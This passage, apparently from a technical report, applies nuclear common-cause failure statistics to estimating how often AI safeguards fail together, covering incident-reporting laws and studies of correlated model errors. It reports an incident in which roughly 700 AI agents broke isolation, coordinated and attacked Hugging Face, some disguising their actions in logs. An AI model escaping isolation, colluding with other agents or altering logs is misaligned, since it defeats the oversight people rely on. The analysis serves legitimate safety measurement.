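The *learning parameter*, s, is the weight of the prior, expressed as a number of imagined failure events. With s = 2 and no prior opinion about the fractions, the lower bound on the fraction of failures that are joint treats both imagined events as single failures, and the upper bound treats both as joint. The half-weighted counts total 41.5, of which 2.5 are joint, so the bounds are 2.5 / 43.5 and 4.5 / 43.5, or 5.7% and 10.3%.

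| How the company reads the three pairs | Single | Joint | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 42 | 1 | 2.2% | 6.7% |
| Half-weights | 39 | 2.5 | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| All joint | 36 | 4 | 9.5% | 14.3% |

Half-weights make the estimate look more precise than it is. If all three pairs are separate failures, the observed share of joint failures is 1 in 43, or 2.3%, well below the half-weighted lower bound. The lower bound with all three pairs counted as separate and the upper bound with all three counted as joint give a range of 2.2% to 14.3%, more than twice as wide as the half-weighted range. Any mix of separate and joint pairs gives bounds inside this range, because counting another pair as joint raises both bounds.

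Averaging would be more defensible with 300 doubtful pairs, provided that each had an even chance of being joint and the pairs were independent, because about half of them would then probably be joint. But the doubt often concerns a rule that applies to all the pairs, such as whether activity an hour apart counts as the same attempt. In that case all three pairs are joint or none are, and the half-weighted counts match neither possibility. An analyst with only a few doubtful events should calculate the bounds both ways and report the whole range. Alternatively, the analyst can check the original logs to find out what happened, which may be more useful than further statistics when three events can move the upper bound from 6.7% to 14.3%.

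### What incident reports leave out

Companies may prefer to count real incidents, which at least reflect what attackers do and can be counted without knowing how many attacks there were. However, the method assumes that single and joint failures are equally likely to be recorded. Records of harmful incidents severely violate this assumption because they omit attacks that only one safeguard missed, which did no harm.

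In the 2,000-attack example, only the 4 triple failures let an attack through, so an incident file would contain 4 events, all joint, for an observed joint-failure fraction of 100%. With s = 2, the bounds would be 67% and 100%. More data would make the bounds worse, because they account for having few events but not for how those events were selected. With 40 such incidents, they would be 95% and 100%, although the true fraction is 10%.

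Partial reporting produces a milder form of the same error. If the company records every joint failure but only one in ten single failures, it will have records of 10 joint failures and 9 single ones, and the joint-failure fraction will appear to be 53%. A company that knew its recording rate could scale the 9 back up to 90, but few would know it. The estimate of 90 would also rest on only 9 observations, so it should not tighten the bounds as much as 90 observed failures would.

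Records built from alerts have the opposite fault. An attack enters such a record when at least one safeguard flags it, after which an engineer looks up what the others did. Attacks that every safeguard missed never appear unless the harm comes to light in some other way. The four ways of recording the same attacks compare as follows:

| What the company records | Single | Double | Triple | Apparent joint-failure fraction |
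|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three safeguards on every attack | 90 | 6 | 4 | 10% |
| Safeguards in sequence | 32 | 2 | 4 | 16% |
| Attacks that at least one safeguard flagged | 90 | 6 | 0 | 6% |
| Attacks that caused harm | 0 | 0 | 4 | 100% |

The alert-based record may be the most dangerous of the four because its fraction looks plausible even though the record omits the events that matter most. Adding known harmful incidents would fill the gap only if the company learned of every one.

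New laws on incident reporting will not supply the missing failures. California's SB 53 applies to developers of the largest AI models and requires them to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law's text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury
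- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage to property
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

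Three of the four definitions require actual harm. Legislators narrowed some of them to incidents that result in harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The New York State Senate's bill text for the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same four definitions. Under either law, a company whose two classifiers both miss a request for a nerve agent has nothing to report if its activity monitor stops the user before any harm occurs.

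Only the deception category might capture near misses, because it does not require harm. However, it covers only models that work against their own developer, so it excludes cases where an ordinary user tricks the safeguards. It also shares a weakness with alert-based records, because a developer cannot report a deception that all its monitors missed and nobody discovered.

Incident reports in California and New York will contain little detail about safeguards. Both states ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Neither asks which safeguards were running or which of them failed. The reporting section of New York's law (New York State Senate, *Reporting*, 2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027, and differs from California's mainly in its deadlines.

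| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Public access to individual reports | Exempt from the public records law | Exempt from the public records law |
| Yearly anonymised summary | From 2027 | From 2028 |

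An anonymised total such as "six critical safety incidents" would be useful to legislators, but nobody could derive an alpha-factor from it. These laws are meant to warn governments of serious danger, not to collect reliability data. A company can still use the incidents it learns about as evidence that a particular joint failure is possible, and as material for new tests. It should not add replays of those attacks to the general tally, because it chose them for having beaten every safeguard.

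Better records would have to come from the developers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed that companies systematically log misbehaviour by AI agents and investigate the worst cases in depth. METR had documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. Researchers could estimate alpha-factors from such a log if it also included the attempts that a safeguard stopped and recorded what the other safeguards did each time.

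### One event or seven hundred

The incident behind METR's proposal shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as one event. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then took part in the attack.

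Suppose a company with the 100 failure events from the earlier test adds an incident of this size, which all three of its safeguards missed. If the company counts the incident as one event, it has 11 joint failures out of 101, or 11%. If it counts one event for each attacking agent, it has 710 out of 800, or 89%. With s = 2, the bounds in the second case are 88.5% and 88.8%, so a single incident would make the estimate look accurate to within a fraction of a percentage point.

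The calculation treats failure events as independent, but these agents shared information on a message board. Wijk and colleagues estimate that one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. Seven hundred agents that learn of the same opening from one another provide little more evidence about the safeguards than the first few did, so counting the attack as one event is much closer to the truth than counting it as 700.

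Counting the incident as one event may still understate the number of demands on the safeguards. The agents began exchanging messages on July 8 and started the attack on July 11, so the safeguards had several days to act. Keeping the agents apart was one demand, and stopping them from attacking an outside company was arguably another. A company that merges everything into a single event must also decide how to count a monitor that raises the alarm on the third day but missed the breach of isolation that made the attack possible.

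A workable rule is to start a new event when the safeguards face a new task, and to keep agents in the same event when they use the same opening or act on one another's information. Other rules are possible, and the company should choose one before it has an incident to classify. Reporting both extremes, as with the three doubtful pairs, would not help much because a range from 11% to 89% could be used to justify almost any decision. Nuclear engineers have not fully settled the matter either. The NRC says its staff have discussed a need for revised guidance in several areas, including failures that affect more than one reactor unit and how analysts group components.

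Such incidents can also damage the record. Wijk and colleagues report that a small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from their data, and that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents disguised some of their actions on a small scale. If a company counts failures from logs that its agents can alter, a missed attack may look like an uneventful session. The company should use logs that the agents cannot write to, and record any gap in them as an unknown result rather than a catch.

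## Bounding the shared fraction when joint failures are rare

In the first section's example, each of the twenty failure events involved only one safeguard, so the observed joint-failure fraction is zero. This is weak evidence that the safeguards never fail together. Twenty events would still include no joint failure 36% of the time if the true fraction were 5%, and 12% of the time if it were 10%.

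Troffaes and colleagues note that the counts of joint failures involving larger numbers of components are often zero, and that observed fractions alone then give no sensible estimate. An analyst has to add information from outside the data, and the standard way is to use a Dirichlet prior.

### Updating one prior

A Dirichlet prior needs two inputs. The first is a value t_j for each alpha-factor, which is what the analyst expects α_j to be before seeing the data. These values add up to one. The second is the learning parameter s. Together they give the prior the same effect as s·t_j imagined events in which exactly j safeguards failed. As a formula, its density at any set of fractions is proportional to

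α_1^(s·t_1 − 1) × α_2^(s·t_2 − 1) × … × α_k^(s·t_k − 1)

Now suppose the record contains N failure events, and exactly j safeguards failed in n_j of them. Under the multinomial distribution, the probability of this record is proportional to α_1^(n_1) × α_2^(n_2) × … × α_k^(n_k). Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, so the powers add:

α_1^(n_1 + s·t_1 − 1) × α_2^(n_2 + s·t_2 − 1) × … × α_k^(n_k + s·t_k − 1)

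The result is another Dirichlet distribution, called the posterior, in which the real events have joined the imagined ones. The mean of each fraction in a Dirichlet distribution is its own count divided by the total count. Therefore

posterior mean of α_j = (n_j + s·t_j) / (N + s)

The same formula can be written as a weighted average of the observed fraction and the prior value:

posterior mean of α_j = [N / (N + s)] × (n_j / N) + [s / (N + s)] × t_j

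With s = 10, the data and the prior count equally after ten failure events, and the data have 90% of the weight after ninety. When n_j is zero, the estimate is s·t_j / (N + s). The data then affect the estimate only through N, which lowers it from the prior value t_j, and the rest depends on the analyst's choice of s and t_j.

### One record, several answers

Kelly and Atwood (2011), in *Finding a Minimally Informative Dirichlet Prior Distribution Using Least Squares*, looked for a prior that would respond well to the sparse data typical of common-cause failures. The four-component group described earlier comes from their example, in which the analyst expects alpha-factors of 0.95, 0.03, 0.015 and 0.005. Of the 36 recorded failure events, 35 involved one component, one involved two, and none involved three or four.

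Kelly and Atwood keep the analyst's expected values and look for the s that makes the prior as uninformative as possible in other respects. No single s satisfies this condition exactly for all four alpha-factors, so they take the closest fit. According to Troffaes and colleagues, when t_1 is near one the answer is close to

s = 1 / [2(1 − t_1)]

which gives s = 10 here. Rearranging the formula gives s(1 − t_1) = ½, so the prior always contains half an imagined joint failure, however rare the analyst expects joint failures to be.

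Other single priors give quite different results. Two standard choices for analysts with no particular opinion are the *uniform prior*, which adds one imagined event to each category, and the *Jeffreys prior*, which adds half an event.

| Prior | s | α_1 | α_2 | α_3 | α_4 | Joint-failure fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's values, s = 2 | 2 | 0.971 | 0.028 | 0.0008 | 0.0003 | 2.9% |
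| Kelly and Atwood | 10 | 0.967 | 0.028 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 3.3% |
| Jeffreys | 2 | 0.934 | 0.039 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 6.6% |
| Uniform | 4 | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 10.0% |

The estimates of α_1 are all between 0.90 and 0.97, but with the same data, the estimate of α_4 is 23 times higher under the uniform prior than under Kelly and Atwood's. If harm occurs only when all four components fail, α_4 matters most, and the 36 events provide almost no information about it. Troffaes and colleagues report that Kelly and Atwood made a similar comparison and thought their result depended too strongly on the prior, particularly for the zero counts.

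The Jeffreys row differs from the published figures. The preprint by Troffaes and colleagues describes this prior as t_j = 0.125 with s = 4, and Walter's *Generalized Bayesian Inference under Prior-Data Conflict* (2013) repeats this. But the four t_j values then sum to 0.5 and the posterior means to 0.95, when both should sum to 1. The Jeffreys prior adds half an imagined event to each of the four categories, which corresponds to t_j = 0.25 and s = 2. The table uses these values.

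The choice of prior can matter even with national data. After Ma and colleagues updated on American plant records for 2006–2020, their priors for pumps and generators still gave alpha-factors about 10–70% lower than the generic priors did.

### Updating every prior at once

Walley, in *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996), proposed a method for analysts with no prior information. His standard problem is a bag of marbles whose contents are unknown. In a version that Bernard uses for teaching in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2006), the first six draws are blue, green, blue, blue, green and red, and the analyst must estimate the probability that a later draw is red. To use a uniform prior, the analyst must first list the possible colours. With three colours, the estimate is (1 + 1) / (6 + 3), or 22%. With ten, it is (1 + 1) / (6 + 10), or 12.5%, even though the seven extra colours may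 not be in the bag.

Estimates of joint failures have the same problem. An analyst could sort Kelly and Atwood's 36 events into "single" and "joint", by the number of components that failed, or by exactly which components failed. Four components can fail in 15 combinations, 11 of which are joint failures. If the analyst adds one imagined event to every category, sorting by exact combination adds 11 imagined joint failures to the one real one.

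| How the analyst sorts the 36 events | Categories | Joint-failure fraction, uniform prior | Walley's bounds, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single or joint | 2 | 5.3% | 2.6% to 7.9% |
| By number of failed components | 4 | 10.0% | 2.6% to 7.9% |
| By which components failed | 15 | 23.5% | 2.6% to 7.9% |

Walley's solution is to fix s and use every possible set of values for the t_j. This choice is called *near-ignorance* because it leaves every alpha-factor free between 0 and 1 before the data arrive. Each prior in the set gives one posterior mean, (n_j + s·t_j) / (N + s). The mean is smallest when t_j is 0 and largest when t_j is 1, so the bounds are

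lower expectation of α_j = n_j / (N + s)

upper expectation of α_j = (n_j + s) / (N + s)

A Dirichlet prior requires every t_j to be greater than zero, so priors in the set can get arbitrarily close to these limits but never reach them.

The posterior mean of the joint-failure fraction is (n_J + s·t_J) / (N + s), where n_J is the number of joint failures and t_J is the sum of the t_j over all the joint categories. Whether there is one joint category or eleven, t_J can be anything from 0 to 1, so the number of categories doesn't affect the bounds, which are n_J / (N + s) and (n_J + s) / (N + s).

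Adding the separate upper bounds for α_2, α_3 and α_4 overstates the upper bound on the joint-failure fraction. In the example, the separate bounds are 3/38, 2/38 and 2/38, which add up to 18%, while the correct bound is 3/38, or 7.9%. The sum is too high because it counts the two imagined events three times, once each as double, triple and quadruple failures.

For the company with twenty single failures and s = 2, the bounds are 0 and 2/22, or 9.1%. The two analysts' estimates in the first section, 0.45% and 4.5%, both fall inside this range because each analyst used a prior that belongs to the set. The gap between the bounds is always s / (N + s), so it depends on the number of failure events, not on whether they were single or joint. It is 100 percentage points before any data, 29 after five events, 9.1 after twenty and 2.0 after a hundred. The lower bound stays at zero until the first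 joint failure. If the company's next failure event is joint, the bounds rise to 1/23 and 3/23, or 4.3% and 13%.

Near-ignorance gives useful bounds only if the analyst treats the record as exact. If the analyst allows even a tiny chance that any failure event is in the wrong category, the bounds on the probability that the next event is joint return to 0 and 100%, and no amount of data will narrow them. This happens because the set includes extreme priors, some of which put nearly all their probability on a group of safeguards whose failures are always joint. A correctly recorded single failure would rule this out. But if records can be wrong, every single failure on file might be a misfiled joint one, and for any record there is a prior extreme enough to make this the most likely explanation. An analyst who wants to model such errors has to set prior bounds that exclude the extremes. The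 alternative is to treat the counts as exact and repeat the calculation under each plausible reading of the record, as with the three doubtful pairs of misses in the previous section.

### Where the true fraction may lie

The bounds apply to the posterior mean, so the true joint-failure fraction can easily exceed the upper bound. For the twenty single failures, the posterior distribution with a mean of 9.1% gives a 42% probability that the true fraction is higher than 9.1%. The company therefore cannot claim, at 95% confidence or any other conventional level, that fewer than 9.1% of its failure events are joint. A claim of that kind needs a credible limit, which would be larger than 9.1%. Troffaes and colleagues left calculating such limits for sets of priors to later work.

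Under the model, the posterior mean of the joint-failure fraction equals the probability that the next failure event will be joint, so Walley's bounds on the mean also bound that probability. If the company expects fifty more failure events, the expected number of joint failures is between 0 and 4.5. That range may be enough to decide how many incident reviewers to hire, but it is not enough to promise a regulator that the fraction is below some limit.

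### Adding prior knowledge

In Kelly and Atwood's example, near-ignorance with s = 2 gives an upper bound of 5.3% for α_4, ten times the value that the analyst expected before seeing any data. An analyst with good grounds for the lower value would want to use them. Following another of Walley's suggestions, Troffaes and colleagues let the analyst set a lowest value L_j and a highest value U_j for each t_j, and a range for s from s_min to s_max. The bounds become

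lower expectation of α_j = the smaller of (n_j + s_min·L_j) / (N + s_min) and (n_j + s_max·L_j) / (N + s_max)

upper expectation of α_j = the larger of (n_j + s_min·U_j) / (N + s_min) and (n_j + s_max·U_j) / (N + s_max)

Only the two ends of the range for s matter, because a rising s moves the posterior mean steadily from the observed fraction towards the prior value. Which end applies depends on whether the prior bound is above or below the observed fraction, n_j / N:

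| | Prior bound below the observed fraction | Prior bound above the observed fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Lower expectation (uses L_j) | s_max | s_min |
| Upper expectation (uses U_j) | s_min | s_max |

If the observed fraction lies between L_j and U_j, both expectations use s_max. If it lies outside, the data contradict what the analyst expected, which is called *prior-data conflict*. One of the two expectations then uses s_min instead, which brings it closer to the data and widens the interval.

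Suppose a company expects 2% to 10% of its failure events to be joint and then records twenty events.

| Joint failures in 20 events | Observed fraction | Bounds with s fixed at 10 | Bounds with s from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.7% to 3.3% | 0.1% to 3.3% |
| 1 | 5% | 4.0% to 6.7% | 4.0% to 6.7% |
| 8 | 40% | 27.3% to 30.0% | 27.3% to 38.6% |

With s fixed, the gap between the bounds is s(U_j − L_j) / (N + s), or 2.7 percentage points in every row. The interval is therefore as narrow after eight joint failures, four times the most the company thought likely, as it is after one. Walter regards this false certainty as a general weakness of the standard Bayesian method, which hides the conflict by averaging a single convenient prior with the data. Letting s vary widens the gap to 11.2 points for eight joint failures and leaves it unchanged for one. The wider interval is a warning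 that either the company's expectation or its data collection needs checking, but it doesn't show which. *Robust Bayesian Reliability for Complex Systems under Prior-Data Conflict* (2016) reports the same behaviour in a method for systems of any layout, though that method does not yet include common-cause failures.

Each t_j has its own range partly for convenience. Troffaes and Kelly (2011), in *Modelling Common-Cause Failures Under Severe Prior Uncertainty*, explain that an arbitrary set of Dirichlet priors is nearly impossible for an analyst to specify and leads to difficult optimisation problems. Separate ranges are simpler, but they must be compatible because the t_j add up to one. If t_1 can't be below 0.95, for instance, t_4 can't be as high as 0.10. The formulas are exact only when some permitted set of t_j reaches each bound.

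### The published bounds

Troffaes and colleagues applied this method to the 36 events in Kelly and Atwood's example. In one version they kept the analyst's four expected values and let only s vary. In another they treated the values as limits, so that α_1 was at least 0.95 and the others were at most 0.03, 0.015 and 0.005.

| | Values as limits, s = 2 | Exact values, s from 1 to 10 | Values as limits, s from 1 to 10 |
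|---|---|---|---|
| α_1 | 0.971 to 0.974 | 0.967 to 0.972 | 0.967 to 0.978 |
| α_2 | 0.026 to 0.028 | 0.0278 to 0.0283 | 0.0217 to 0.0283 |
| α_3 | 0 to 0.0008 | 0.0004 to 0.0033 | 0 to 0.0033 |
| α_4 | 0 to 0.0003 | 0.0001 to 0.0011 | 0 to 0.0011 |

The lower bound for α_2 in the last column differs from the preprint's value of 0.0270, which incorrectly uses s = 1. The prior lower bound of 0 is below the observed fraction of 1/36, so the formula requires s = 10 and gives 1/46, or 0.0217. The upper bound of 0.978 for α_1 confirms the correction, because it leaves only 0.022 for all joint failures together.

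The first column shows why a single low value of s can be dangerous when the prior bounds are narrow. Before the data, the upper bound for α_4 was 0.5%. After 36 events without a quadruple failure, it is 0.026%, nineteen times lower. Yet if the true value were 0.5%, 36 events would include no quadruple failure 83% of the time. The bound drops steeply because a prior with so little weight and an expected value of 0.5% assigns a small probability to quadruple failures being common and a large probability to their hardly ever happening. Thirty-six events without one are enough to make it unlikely that they are common. An analyst who instead believes that the fraction is close to 0.5% needs a larger s. With s = 10, the upper bound falls only to 0.11%.

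In *Common-Cause Failure in Wind Turbines*, Troffaes and Kelly (2011) conclude that an interval for s is necessary whenever the prior bounds are informative, but that a single value can be adequate under near-ignorance. The next section covers how to choose the interval.

In the last column, the bounds on the joint-failure fraction are 2.2% and 3.3%, one minus the bounds for α_1. Near-ignorance with s = 2 gave 2.6% and 7.9%. Most of the improvement is in the upper bound, and it comes from the analyst's assumption that t_1 is at least 0.95. The 36 events are consistent with that assumption but could not have established it. Nuclear engineers can support such a limit with records from other plants. For a new group of AI safeguards, the limit would mostly be an opinion, and the 3.3% upper bound would be no better founded than that opinion.

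### Combining the bounds with a failure rate

To find how often joint failures happen, an analyst also needs q_t, the total failure rate of one component, which may be uncertain too. Troffaes and colleagues handle it in a similar way, with a set of *Gamma* priors (a family of distributions suited to rates). Each prior has an expected rate v and a weight u, measured in years of imagined observation. If one component fails M times in T years, the posterior mean is

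(M + u·v) / (T + u)

An analyst can't start from near-ignorance about such a rate. A rate per year has no upper limit, so if v can take any value, the upper expectation is infinite whatever the data. The analyst must therefore set an upper limit on v. This problem doesn't arise for AI safeguards when the company measures misses per demand, because that is a probability and can't exceed one.

The paper's example uses fictional but realistic numbers for north-east England. Two identical power lines supply a group of customers, who lose power only when both lines fail. In national statistics, the failure rate of such a line is within 50% of 0.35 a year, and 10–20% of failure events involve both lines. Over twelve years, these two lines had 11 failure events, 3 of which involved both lines.

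The 8 single and 3 double failures make 14 line failures in 24 line-years. With u = 3 and v between 0.175 and 0.525, the expected failure rate of one line is between (14 + 0.525) / 27 = 0.538 and (14 + 1.575) / 27 = 0.577 a year.

For the alpha-factors, Troffaes and colleagues let s range from 1 to 4. The observed share of double failures is 3 in 11, or 27%, which is above the national range, so this is a case of prior-data conflict. The lower expectation of α_2 uses s = 4 and the upper one uses s = 1:

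lower: (3 + 4 × 0.1) / (11 + 4) = 22.7%

upper: (3 + 1 × 0.2) / (11 + 1) = 26.7%

With s fixed at 4, the upper expectation would have been 25.3%.

The rate of double failures is q_2 = [2α_2 / (1 + α_2)] × q_t, where the term in brackets is the share of one line's failures that also involve the other line. The mean of this ratio is not the ratio of the means, and there is no simple formula for it. Troffaes and colleagues approximate it with a series and find bounds of 0.360 and 0.410, with an error of at most 0.006. Subtracting the error from the lower bound, adding it to the upper one and multiplying by the bounds on q_t gives

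(0.360 − 0.006) × 0.538 = 0.19 double failures a year

(0.410 + 0.006) × 0.577 = 0.24 double failures a year

Multiplying the two parts assumes that learning one would not change the analyst's estimate of the other. This is only approximately true here, because each double failure in the record raises both the line failure rate and the estimate of α_2.

The lines failed together 3 times in 12 years, or 0.25 times a year, which is just above the upper bound. The difference comes from the national statistics, which imply fewer line failures and a smaller share of double failures. The observed failure rate of a line, 14 failures in 24 line-years or 0.58 a year, is also above the national range. This second conflict does not widen the bounds, because u has a single value.

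The published interval of 0.19 to 0.24 a year shows how far the expected rate moves as the prior varies within the chosen limits. An operator could easily misread it as the range in which the true rate probably lies, but it would not be that range even if the limits were perfectly chosen. A conventional 90% confidence interval for the rate, based on the three double failures alone, is much wider, running from 0.07 to 0.65 a year.

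## Choosing the learning parameter and the prior bounds

If a kind of failure has never occurred, the upper bound on its fraction depends heavily on the analyst's choice of the learning parameter s and the highest prior value U. The learning parameter expresses how readily the analyst changes their mind, so it can be set by asking them a few questions. U is a claim about the safeguards and needs to be supported by evidence.

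### Eliciting s

Few people can say how many imagined observations their opinion is worth. Troffaes and colleagues follow the statistician I. J. Good and ask about imaginary results instead. They give two rules:

- s_max is the number of single failures, with no joint ones, that would make the analyst halve the upper probability of a joint failure.
- s_min is the number of joint failures, with no single ones, that would make the analyst halve the lower probability of a single failure.

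Both rules follow from the formula for the posterior mean. After m single failures, the upper expectation of α_j is s_max × U_j / (m + s_max), which is half of U_j when m equals s_max. After m joint failures, the lower expectation of α_1 is s_min × L_1 / (m + s_min), which is half of L_1 when m equals s_min.

For Kelly and Atwood's four components, Troffaes and colleagues chose s_max = 10 and s_min = 1. With these values, ten single failures halve the upper probability of a joint failure, but only one joint failure is needed to halve the lower probability of a single failure. For the two power lines, they lowered s_max to 4 because the record contained no zero counts. This lets the data influence the prior, so a company would do better to fix both values before it runs its tests.

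The analyst can check each answer by looking at what else it implies. With s_max = 10 and a lower prior bound of zero, ten failure events, all joint, would raise the lower probability of a joint failure only to one half. An analyst who would be surer than that should choose a smaller s_max. With s_min = 1, one joint failure and no other data would raise the upper probability of a joint failure to at least one half.

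A sensible answer to the halving question depends on U for the joint-failure fraction. Suppose the true fraction equals U. If U is 2%, ten failure events in a row would all be single 82% of the time, so such a run is a poor reason to halve the estimate. If U is 20%, the same run would happen only 11% of the time, and halving after ten events or fewer seems reasonable. Kelly and Atwood's formula for s follows the same pattern, giving 25 when the analyst expects 2% of failures to be joint and 2.5 when the analyst expects 20%. An analyst who lowers U should therefore usually raise s_max.

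### Is s = 2 too small?

Analysts who use Walley's model typically set s to 2. Troffaes and colleagues call this an "excessively poor choice" for Kelly and Atwood's 36 events, because it pulls estimates for failures that have never occurred too close to zero. By the halving rule, s = 2 means that two single failures halve the probability of a quadruple failure, even though anyone would expect to see two single failures.

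Varying s and U separately shows how much of the problem comes from s. These are the upper bounds on α_4 for the same 36 events:

| Highest prior value for α_4 | s = 2 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.026% | 0.11% |
| 5% | 0.26% | 1.1% |
| 100% (near-ignorance) | 5.3% | 22% |

The near-ignorance bound with s = 2 is 48 times the 0.11% that Troffaes and colleagues get from their informative limits with s as high as 10. So when the prior limits are wide, the value of s that they reject can give a far more cautious bound than the one they recommend. Raising s from 2 to 10 multiplies the bound by about four in every row, while lowering U from 100% to 0.5% divides it by 200.

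Raising s can't correct a U that is too low, because the upper bound approaches U as s grows but never exceeds it. If the true fraction is 5% and the analyst has set U at 0.5%, no choice of s will bring the upper bound near 5% until quadruple failures appear. Near-ignorance with s = 10 makes the upper bound too high, because it weighs ten imagined quadruple failures against 36 real events. A value of s near 2 suits wide limits and a larger one suits narrow limits, but justifying U takes most of the effort.

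### How nuclear analysts borrow

Nuclear analysts with too little data of their own take their starting values from other plants. *UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models* (Rowlands and El-Shanawany, 2014) describes this practice for Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors, a small fleet with many components that water-cooled reactors lack. Preliminary estimates from the fleet's own records put α_3 and all higher alpha-factors at zero. For types of equipment that other reactors also use, analysts can use the NRC's database or an international exchange of common-cause failure records. For other equipment, the NRC publishes general starting values labelled "No Data (Prior Only)", which it allows where no reasonable set of data approximates the event in question. Analysts can then update these values with local failures.

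British analysts had previously relied on a checklist called the Unified Partial Method. It scores a system in eight areas, such as physical separation, safety culture and how well people understand the design, and converts the scores into a beta factor without any failure data. Rowlands and El-Shanawany object that its weights came from electrical systems and discussions with engineers, and so have little connection with operating experience. An AI company could write a similar checklist from the dependencies in the first section, such as shared training data and shared vendors, but its weights would have even less basis in experience, because nobody seems to have measured how much each item should count.

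Rowlands and El-Shanawany also show that setting a prior for each alpha-factor separately can produce estimates that don't add up to 1. They invented a record of 11 single, 2 double, 1 triple and no quadruple failures, and gave each of the four fractions its own flat prior. The four estimates add up to 1.12 because each flat prior has an average of one half, so the four averages add up to 2 before any data are included.

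Borrowing works only as well as the two kinds of equipment match, and even the figures for pumps and strainers differ a good deal from the generic ones. AI safeguards seem to have no pool of records to borrow from. The nearest substitutes are experiments in which several AI models attempted the same tasks.

### Programs written by AI models

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) followed up the Knight–Leveson experiment with programs written by AI. They gave the original missile-launch specification to five coding tools running 23 different models, and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a screen of 200 cases. The researchers then ran those 48 programs on the same million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

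The most common fault was geometrical. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many of the programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the language or the tool did not remove the overlap in failures. A correlation is defined only when both programs in a pair failed at least once, and of the 146 such pairs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

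This experiment is a poor source for a joint-failure fraction. The worst program failed on 10,469 inputs, so at most 429 of at least 10,469 failure events were joint, or at most 4.1%. Because that one program produced most of the single failures, the fraction is a poor measure of how often the other programs failed together. The ratio of joint failures to the number expected under independence is also unstable. It is 3.7 for all 48 programs and 155 for the 13 in Pascal, although the number of joint failures is nearly the same (429 and 419).

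Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues had every possible set of three programs vote, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the sets never failed. They caution that a single specification may not represent other kinds of software.

A broader test comes from Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three styles of prompt. The problems came from a collection of 1,651, many of which were so easy or so hard that the programs would have differed little. For each set of three or five programs, they calculated how much a majority vote would improve reliability if failures were independent, and then how much it did improve:

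effectiveness = (actual gain from voting) / (gain expected under independence)

The result was 0.43 for sets of three and 0.44 for sets of five, and it fell below 0.3 when every program came from the same model. With five programs, voting raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which implies that it would have raised it to about 0.95 if the programs had failed independently. The choice of models mattered much more than the language or prompt.

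Part of the shortfall arises because the calculation assumes that under independence every test is equally hard. Tests that every model fails therefore lower the score even if the models have nothing else in common. Nogueira and colleagues partly allow for this in their analysis of paired failures by separating ordinary tests from edge cases. They also read the code and found that programs with different patterns of failure often had the same underlying fault. The study is good evidence that joint failures are common among AI models, but an analyst setting prior bounds cannot convert an effectiveness score into an alpha-factor.

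### Nine judges and two votes

Classifying text is closer than writing programs to what a safeguard does. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The study used 1,000 items and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer to each. The models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the items, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391.

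Kohli converts the correlation into an *effective number of votes*, which is the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much as that of the actual panel. For k judges with an average correlation ρ, it is

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more judges of the same kind to the panel brings this number closer to 1/ρ, or about 2.6, but never above it. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for its best member.

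Using models from different developers helped little, since two models from the same developer had a correlation only 0.047 higher than two from different developers. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step slightly raised the average correlation, to 0.456. On a different task, in which the judges chose the better of two answers, the average correlation was still 0.44, even though the majority was right 93% of the time.

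Ghanem and Al-Bander use this panel to estimate a beta factor. They round the effective number of votes to two, which implies a correlation of about 0.44, and assume that each reviewer misses 10% of faults. With these values, the common-shock formulas give a shock in 4.6% of cases and a beta factor of about 0.46. For comparison, they report that the beta factor expected under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, is 0.005 to 0.05 for programmable equipment of diverse design. They call the step from judges to auditors "indicative, not established".

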